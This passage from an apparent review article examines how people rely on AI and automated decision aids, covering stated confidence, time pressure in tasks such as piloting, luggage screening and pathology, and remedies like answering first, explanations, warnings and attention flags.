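### Confidence stated by the machine

Many aids give a figure, such as "80% confident", with each recommendation. If the figure is accurate, it should help people decide when to follow the aid. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only 2%. But accurate scores do not always help. In the first study by Ma and colleagues, showing people the AI's well-calibrated confidence made them follow it less, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change.

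A machine's stated confidence can also influence how sure people are of their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people do an income-guessing task in three stages of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

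Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80% while they worked with the AI, and part of this shift remained after they stopped working with it. They rated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer, so they were not simply reacting to its advice on that question. The shift occurred whether the AI advised, shared the decision or decided alone, with no detectable difference between these roles.

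The AI's 80% confidence matched its own accuracy but not that of the participants. A person who is right 64% of the time becomes more overconfident by moving from 70% confidence to 75%, and less overconfident by moving from 90% to 85%. Accuracy did not change noticeably across the three stages, so improvement at the task cannot explain the change in confidence. Because everyone worked with the same AI, some of the change could have come from growing familiarity with the task, but familiarity alone would not explain why confidence moved partly back when the AI was removed. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect.

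### Learning to correct a miscalibrated machine

Feedback can also teach people how far to trust a machine's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

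The AI was right half the time in every group, but its stated confidence differed between groups. The best rule was to trust it only when its stated confidence was above 75% in the overconfident version, or above 25% in the underconfident version. A reversed version was right more often when its stated confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
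|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. The reversed version was much harder, and 44% of its users failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group. People seem able to learn that "90%" from a particular machine should be read as a lower figure, but many cannot accept that it means the machine is probably wrong.

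This is encouraging for users of overconfident aids, but Li and Steyvers made the overconfidence unusually easy to learn. Participants had no useful judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's, the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones very clearly, and feedback followed every trial. The film participants had only six questions, and the fluent answers they saw came with no stated confidence to correct. A doctor who learns the true diagnosis weeks later, and only for some patients, would need far more than 50 cases to discover how overconfident an aid is.

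## Experiments under time pressure

People in a hurry often accept more of an aid's recommendations, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose someone choosing between two options is right 85% of the time and an aid is right 75% of the time. With nothing else to go on, the person should keep their own answer whenever the two disagree. But if a deadline cuts the person's accuracy to 65%, following the aid every time would raise it to 75%.

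Someone who always follows the aid accepts all 25 of its wrong recommendations, so counting accepted errors would make this sensible change look like much worse judgment. A better test is whether hurried people still reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Someone who accepts 90% of the aid's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones would score 80 in the example, which is better than the aid alone. Someone who accepts 90% of both would score 70, because they are no more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.

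### Telling a pilot what is wrong or what to do

Ice on an aircraft can force a pilot to act quickly. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the problem (for example, ice on the tail), and nine had a command display that gave instructions (for example, to raise the flaps).

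Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid. Wrong information hurt their performance more when it came from a command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

A pilot who reads a wrong status report still has to choose an action, and may notice while doing so that the report doesn't fit how the aircraft is handling. When the aid gives a command instead, the pilot doesn't have to make that choice and so may miss the error. Similarly, pilots in the flight-planning study treated the computer's suggested route as the default. Errors are also harder to spot in unfamiliar conditions, because the pilot has less experience to compare the advice with.

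Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be better than command displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This is good advice if both displays help about equally when they are right. But if commands saved vital seconds, a command display that was very rarely wrong might still do more good. Every approach in the experiment was urgent, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the lack of time. The groups were also small.

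### Searching luggage against the clock

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) isolated the effect of a deadline by giving participants in two luggage-screening experiments either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some participants worked without an aid, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had an aid of low reliability.

In one experiment, the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image, and the shorter deadline reduced performance with or without the aid. In the other, the advice appeared after they had inspected it, and the shorter deadline reduced performance only among those without the aid. Perhaps people who have already searched can use the advice to make up for what they missed, while people who see it first let it replace part of the search. Because the two orders were tested in separate experiments,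 the comparison between them is less secure than the comparison between deadlines.

Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. With only two possible answers, overruling an aid improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled recommendations are wrong, which is hard to achieve when the aid is very reliable.

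In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024), Rieger and Manzey also recorded how thoroughly people searched. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, using the mouse to reveal it piece by piece. Time pressure made them worse at telling images that contained a target from those that did not when they worked without help, but not when they had a highly reliable aid.

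Participants searched less when they were short of time and also when they had an aid, so the aid's accuracy made up for evidence they had not examined. They still did worse than the aid alone, whether or not they were short of time. A partial search may make someone doubt a recommendation without showing whether the doubt is justified.

Time pressure does not always make people depend more on an aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 people searched X-ray images for guns and knives, with 5 or 10 seconds per image. For half of the images, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Average accuracy was 90.4% with the 10-second limit and 83.7% with the 5-second limit, but the researchers found no sign that participants depended more on the aid when they had less time.

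People searching bags for weapons had little reason to rely on the aid, since they were more accurate than it was when they had ten seconds and about as accurate when they had five. Overall, they did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The aid also led them to stop searching earlier when a bag contained no weapon.

### When haste improves the result

Stephen Rice, Hughes and colleagues (2008) found a more favourable effect of time pressure in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*. People depended more on an aid when they were short of time, and their performance could improve as a result. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the aid's reliability in a simulation where participants had to detect targets from a drone. Hurried participants depended more on the aid, which improved overall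 performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

In another experiment, by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid, according to Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). A follow-up, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, used an aid that was right 95% of the time.

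With an aid that good, having less time could help. Suppose an unhurried person rejects 12 of the aid's 95 right recommendations and 3 of its 5 wrong ones. They score 83 + 3 = 86. A hurried person who accepts everything catches none of the aid's mistakes but scores 95. The deadline raises the score by keeping people from overriding the aid, not by improving their judgment.

The benefit of time pressure also depends on how hard the task is. Tunstall and Rice found that it was smaller when targets were easy to find. If a glance is enough to see the target, a hurried person can still judge well, so deferring to the aid helps less.

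These conditions may explain why Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey did not find the same effect. They point out that the earlier studies used much shorter deadlines, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid. In their own study, the aid was only moderately reliable and the task was not very difficult. An aid that is no better than its user cannot produce the kind of gain that Rice and colleagues found.

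### Matching faces after a brief look

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 participants a difficult task and a good aid. Participants had to say whether two photographs, which disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, showed the same person. They gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. The instructions correctly stated that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

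The table shows their average accuracy, with the figures before the advice worked out from the averages in the paper.

| Time to see the faces | Accuracy before the advice | Accuracy after the advice | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |

The aid helped most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds. But at every speed, they scored below the 92.3% they could have reached by copying the aid, so they relied on it far too little.

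Participants changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues note that hurried participants made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. If participants were initially right on about half of the trials where the system was wrong, they changed their answer in roughly 48% of disagreements after two seconds and 46% after ten. Almost all of the extra switching could therefore come from the extra disagreements rather than a greater willingness to defer under time pressure.

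Participants were much more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were less confident in their own. When they had only guessed, they switched on 30% of trials where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had said they were definitely right, they switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. These figures are only a rough guide because they include trials where the person and the system already agreed, but they provide little evidence that people could recognise wrong advice.

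Hua and colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced accuracy by 44% of its initial level after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. Each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out a real difference.

Like participants in the estimation experiments, these people had no way to check the advice, because they could not look at the photographs again after receiving it.

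### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 professionals who examine tissue samples (25 pathologists, two trainees and one other pathology staff member). More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

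The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The table shows how far, on average, participants' estimates were from the true percentage.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Participants' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI, and the countdown seemed to do less harm when they had the AI's help, though that second difference could easily be chance. Everyone worked alone first, so practice could also explain some of the improvement.

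For a patient, whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test matters more than the exact percentage. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, which one method of DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side. In 67 of 560 assessments with the AI, participants moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases. The other 38 were negative consultations, in which participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

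By this measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. Both can be true because the measure counts only whether an estimate crosses the threshold, regardless of how much its error changes.

Some of the 38 negative consultations might have happened without the AI, because a pathologist who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% two weeks later. No group assessed the images twice without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how often this happened.

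Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The errors in them were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points rather than 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely within both groups. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five.

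*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, offers a possible reason for the larger errors. In the negative consultations, a measure of movement towards the AI's figure rose from 0.58 without the countdown to 0.65 with it. This difference is also small compared with the variation between cases.

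There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI across all 560 assessments. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate comparison of each participant's average reliance at the two speeds also found an increase, one that chance would rarely produce.

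This increase in reliance on the AI may have been close to the right size. The countdown raised participants' unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, which justified giving the AI more weight. If participants' errors were independent of the AI's, the formula for the best weight gives an increase of 0.05 to 0.06, whether the AI's typical error was 10 points or 20. The observed increase was 0.07.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether participants could still recognise bad advice under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues did not analyse this separately for hurried and unhurried assessments. Across both speeds, participants gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. The gap between these weights probably exaggerates their ability to tell good advice from bad. If someone's first estimate was far off by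 bad luck, a second attempt would tend to be closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's figure, even if they ignored the advice.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Relying on it less could protect them from the AI's mistakes but also make them miss good advice.

### Which form of help suits a deadline?

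An aid can give advice at once or after the user has answered. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using puzzles in which people chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a less effective one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. The AI averaged 0.70 and gave a short explanation with each recommendation.

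In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. Others saw no timers. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its answer was wrong or second-best.

| Condition | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Matched the AI's faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
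| No timers, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No timers, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, advice after own answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timers, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, advice after own answer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the timing of the advice made little difference. With timers, people who saw the advice before answering worked faster and accepted more of its faulty answers than people who saw it afterwards, but the two groups' scores were not significantly different. At these rates, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score nearly 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and nearly 17 points for someone who answered first.

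For a doctor with a long queue, the faster method could therefore be better even though it leads to more overreliance. The calculation would change if the AI's errors were much more harmful than other mistakes. Counting an unseen patient the same as one who receives the wrong medicine, as this calculation does, will also often be unreasonable.

Whether advice should come before or after the user's own answer may depend on the user. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how often they accepted faulty answers. Under time pressure, the more accepting half scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and used only participants who received a mixture of the two kinds of help, so it is better grounds for further testing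 than for design decisions.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute periods with and without timers. After a timed period, people kept much of their faster pace once the timer was gone. Other experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure may therefore understate the effect of a deadline.

Showing people more of the reasoning behind a recommendation might also reduce the effects of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. In particular, they caught fewer of the aid's errors, according to *The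 Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

This result is more direct evidence than a higher acceptance rate that haste can weaken people's judgment of advice. Giving participants more information about the reasoning improved their decisions but did not remove the harm from the shorter deadline. Hurried people have less time to read extra information.

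### Why the results conflict

*Offloading Score* (2026) says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance, and uses this assumption to validate a new measure of reliance on AI. If the measure works, programmers with one hour for a task should score higher than those with four. The assumption is plausible when an AI can write the code and save most of the work, but the experiment by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey shows that it is less safe when someone still has to search an X-ray image.

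Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments as evidence that people rely less on aids when time is short. Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiments to support the idea that time pressure may increase overreliance, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. These two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because participants may have accepted many wrong recommendations for reasons other than the deadline.

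Studies disagree partly because experimenters shorten different stages of the decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the advice, while giving them less time after the advice usually reduced it, perhaps because they already had an answer and no time to reconsider.

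Under a deadline, people may therefore be more likely to give whichever answer they already have when time runs out. The aid's recommendation is the quickest answer available if it is on the screen from the start, as it was for the puzzle solvers, but people who have already committed to an answer can give their own more quickly. This is similar to anchoring. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time helped people move away from an AI's recommendation.

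Whether people see the advice first cannot explain all the differences between results. Participants in the 2021 luggage study saw the advice first but did not depend on it more when hurried. That aid performed no better than they did, whereas Rice and colleagues found gains with highly reliable aids. Experiments can therefore reach different results because people respond sensibly to different aids.

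The effect of time pressure may also depend on the source of the advice. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by van Rossum (2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human. When they had enough time, they tended to disagree with an AI that was only 60% accurate. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make them rely more on an AI that was 80% accurate. With a human adviser, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

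Whether people catch mistakes under a deadline probably depends most on how long the advice takes to check. A deadline does little harm if a glance is enough, as with Tunstall and Rice's easy targets. It also has little effect on checking if the evidence is no longer available, as in the face-matching task. It does the most harm when people can check the advice but need time to do so. For example, cutting the time limit from 25 seconds to 12 would prevent a check that takes 20 seconds.

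Time pressure may also affect people in ways their choices do not reveal. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without AI advice, in either 15 or 4 seconds. They reported no effect of the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked. However, the share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance, because people who follow advice both to attack and to hold back may attack just as often as they would without it. Participants did feel less responsible with the AI (69 instead of 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and slightly less responsible when hurried (71 instead of 73).

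Most of these experiments set a time limit for each item, but pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many samples to assess. A pathologist with an hour for 60 samples can move quickly through the obvious ones and spend five minutes on one where the AI's figure looks odd. A ten-second countdown prevents this, so it may make professionals look worse at catching errors than they are in a busy laboratory. The countdown is more realistic for accidents in which people have only seconds to decide and can't save time on easier cases.

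## Experiments that try to improve reliance

A remedy that makes people more sceptical of bad advice may also make them more sceptical of good advice. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases with two options each, and people accept 95% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. They decide 84 cases correctly. After a warning, they accept 88% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by a third, but they now decide only about 82 cases correctly, because the smaller drop in acceptance applies to four times as many cases.

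Some remedies have come up already, such as status displays, models that people can adjust, and practice that calibrates people's confidence or teaches them to correct the machine's confidence. Other experiments change when people see the advice, what comes with it, or how much of the answer it reveals.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation immediately may never form their own view. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs intended to make people think first, an approach they called *cognitive forcing*. People had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. The 199 participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing ingredients. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than when a suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. However, they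 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, more directly tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's prediction. They asked 298 people to judge whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using facts such as grades and unpaid fees. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the students. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer. Within each half, some also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

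Answering first made overreliance worse, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. The published averages imply that participants overall accepted about half of the wrong predictions and 82% of the right ones. That would mean they accepted roughly 56% of wrong predictions when they answered first and 45% when they didn't. Agreement with the AI across all cases rose much less, and that rise could have been due to chance, so there is little sign that answering first reduced underreliance. Answering first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8. Across the whole experiment, participants' final answers were 73% accurate, the same as the AI's.

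Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. People may also realize how unsure they are when they work through a difficult case. But every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, so one or two unusual students among those four could have had a large influence on the result. Participants also received £3 however well they did.

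By contrast, Swaroop and colleagues' hurried puzzle solvers accepted fewer faulty answers when they answered first, though their scores did not clearly improve. Spillner and colleagues describe a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. This is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in the extra cases they rejected. Researchers need the first answer to measure negative consultations, but answering first does not reliably prevent them.

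Skilled people can do very well with this procedure. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams. In each of 1,440 decisions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better with the AIs than the people or the AIs alone. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of cases.

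The teams did much worse when one of the AIs repeated their own mistake, failing to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second opinion that agrees with the first can therefore make a wrong answer harder to correct. Every team answered before seeing the AIs' answers, so the tournament results don't show how much this order contributed to the teams' success. The players also knew the subject well and chose which AIs to work with.

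### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Explaining an AI's recommendation can help people spot a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

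Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it.

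A simplified example shows why the time needed to check advice matters. Suppose a person earns 10p for each right answer, and an aid is wrong on one question in five. A check that always reveals the right answer earns them an extra 2p per question on average. If checking takes a minute and the person values that minute at 5p, they should accept the advice unchecked. If an explanation cuts the check to 15 seconds, which they value at 1.25p, checking becomes worthwhile. If the explanation takes a minute to verify, they should still accept the advice unchecked, however clearly the explanation is written.

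The form of the explanation also seemed to matter in the quiz tournament. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Teams could check these clues immediately because they had the question in front of them. But the researchers did not assign the explanations at random, and AIs that cited clues may also have given better answers.

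In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can increase negative consultations. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's judgment and could then revise their answer. Of the 200, 102 also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's judgment. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

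On average, participants changed about 1.0 right answer to a wrong one (a negative consultation) and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones (a positive consultation), so taking the AI's advice left them with about 0.4 fewer right answers out of 12. The correlations in the paper imply that people who saw explanations had about 0.3 more negative consultations than the others and about 0.1 more positive ones. Chance alone would produce a difference in negative consultations at least this large about one time in seven, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations made people's decisions worse.

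The researchers instead base their argument on a statistical model of participants' answers to questions about the AI. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the result, and negative consultations were more common among people who held either belief. Once the model controlled for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent had fewer negative consultations. This is plausible, since an explanation could help someone spot a mistake and also make them trust the machine too much. But participants answered the questions after finishing the task, and someone who had followed the AI a lot might have described it as competent to justify having done so.

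### Warnings about error

It is easy to warn people that an aid can be wrong, but the warning doesn't identify which recommendations to reject. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments where participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with an AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, all of the same type, with a 60–40 split between the colours.

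In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were right, and the rest got no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that received no advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across its two versions of the task.

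| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% right | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had advice | 4% | 6% |

The warnings reduced overreliance in the first two experiments, but in the third they had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate, but the evidence for this is weak, because the groups given these two figures did not differ significantly. Ignorance of the AI's errors was not the main problem, since the students who got no figure followed the most wrong advice even though their estimate of the error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true 17%.

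The experiments found little sign that the warnings caused underreliance. When the AI was right about samples with an equally close split, students who knew that 20% of its advice was wrong made errors 7% of the time, compared with 5% for those who got no figure. Across all 60 samples, the warning raised accuracy from about 94% to 96% in the first experiment. In the third, both groups with advice were right about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for people working alone. Warned participants in that experiment rated their trust in medical AI at 6.2 out of 9, and the others rated theirs at 6.3.

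Warnings were unusually likely to help in these experiments. People could see the right answer for themselves and were much more accurate than the AI, which was right on only 83% of the samples, so ignoring it would do little harm to their scores. The same warning could lower people's scores when the aid is more accurate than they are.

People also kept repeating the AI's mistake after they stopped receiving its advice, which is a separate harm. The warning seems to have reduced these errors in the second experiment. In the third, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never received advice, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence that the warning helped.

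### Checking more without choosing better

In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested warnings on a task that took more work to check. They gave 93 people, mostly students, a dashboard that rated applicants for two jobs. For each job, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening the applicants' details.

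One group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check the ratings. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it. A control group received only basic instructions. Each cell below shows the number for the first job, followed by the number for the second.

| Group | Detailed pages opened | Right applicants chosen, out of 5 |
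|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.3, 8.4 | 4.10, 4.46 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2, 14.8 | 4.39, 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5, 9.9 | 4.16, 4.19 |

The warning led people to check more, though the difference in detailed pages viewed was statistically significant only for the first job. It did not significantly change how many of the right applicants they chose. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on either result. Every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. The study also did not separate people who accepted an overrated applicant from those who missed the underrated one.

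Across all participants, those who checked more also chose better. But the warning increased checking without measurably improving accuracy, so the link may exist partly because careful or able people both check more and choose better.

Warned participants rated the quality of their decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group. This resembles the illusion of control among the production planners, who grew more confident without getting better results. But the rating measures satisfaction imperfectly. Two of its four questions asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so anyone who checked more would score higher.

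### Saying when to think instead of what to do

An aid can also flag that a decision deserves attention without recommending an answer. In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, who played full games. In some games, an AI showed the players the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

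Players did better with either kind of help than alone. Showing them the move improved the immediate decision more, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Flags made them slow down and think, and they also played better afterwards. Being shown the move still helped more overall, even for experts, who gained over 70% as much from flags. Weaker players gained less from flags than experts did.

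Poulidis and colleagues suggest that the shown move interrupted players' thinking and left them unprepared for what came next. The move itself may also have been part of the problem. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program chooses the move that is best if the player follows it up perfectly. For example, one move might win 90% of the time with perfect follow-up but 40% with the player's own, while a simpler move wins 70% with perfect follow-up and 60% with the player's own. A program that advises on only one move should recommend the simpler one.

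A player could lose the game by following correct advice, but this would not be relying on the aid too much in the usual sense. Ordinary measures of reliance score each decision separately, so they would not reflect the loss.

The chess AI was extremely accurate, so the experiment does not show whether flags protect people from wrong advice. A flag also tells a player that there is something worth finding, which is valuable information in itself. An aid that flagged too many ordinary positions would waste time and might teach people to ignore it, as false alarms do. Flags are little use to someone who has no time to think. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs to be told what to do.

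### Different help for different tasks

Cohen and colleagues' April 2026 paper compared several kinds of help on two tasks. In the experiment described earlier, 80 people answered verbal logic questions. In another, 100 people solved visual pattern puzzles. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six.

The table shows how often participants followed the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with right ones. Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong one does not count as a correction. The accuracy of the puzzle solvers who received explanations is calculated from the other two columns.

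| Task and help | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: no AI | – | – | 24.6% |
| Puzzles: answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
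| Logic: answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, AI-written explanations reduced both kinds of error, and the people who saw them were the only group to clearly beat the AI's own 60%. On the puzzles, the AI's answer alone gave most of the benefit. Probabilities seemed to help people most in catching the AI's mistakes, but the differences between the kinds of help could have been due to chance. The results are good evidence that explanations that work on one task may not work on another, but much weaker evidence that probabilities are the right choice for visual puzzles.

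Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may suit written questions, but that cannot explain why the AI's explanations did better than the experts' on the same questions. The experts' explanations came from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues and may have suited these questions or these readers less well.

People were most accurate with the probabilities on the puzzles and with the AI's explanations on the logic questions, and they also rated these forms of help highest for understanding, clarity and trust. With cognitive forcing, by contrast, people had to give up satisfaction for accuracy. Ratings matched accuracy less well among the other forms of help. On the logic questions, people rated their trust slightly higher with probabilities than with expert explanations (4.0 and 3.8 out of 5), although they got fewer answers right with probabilities.

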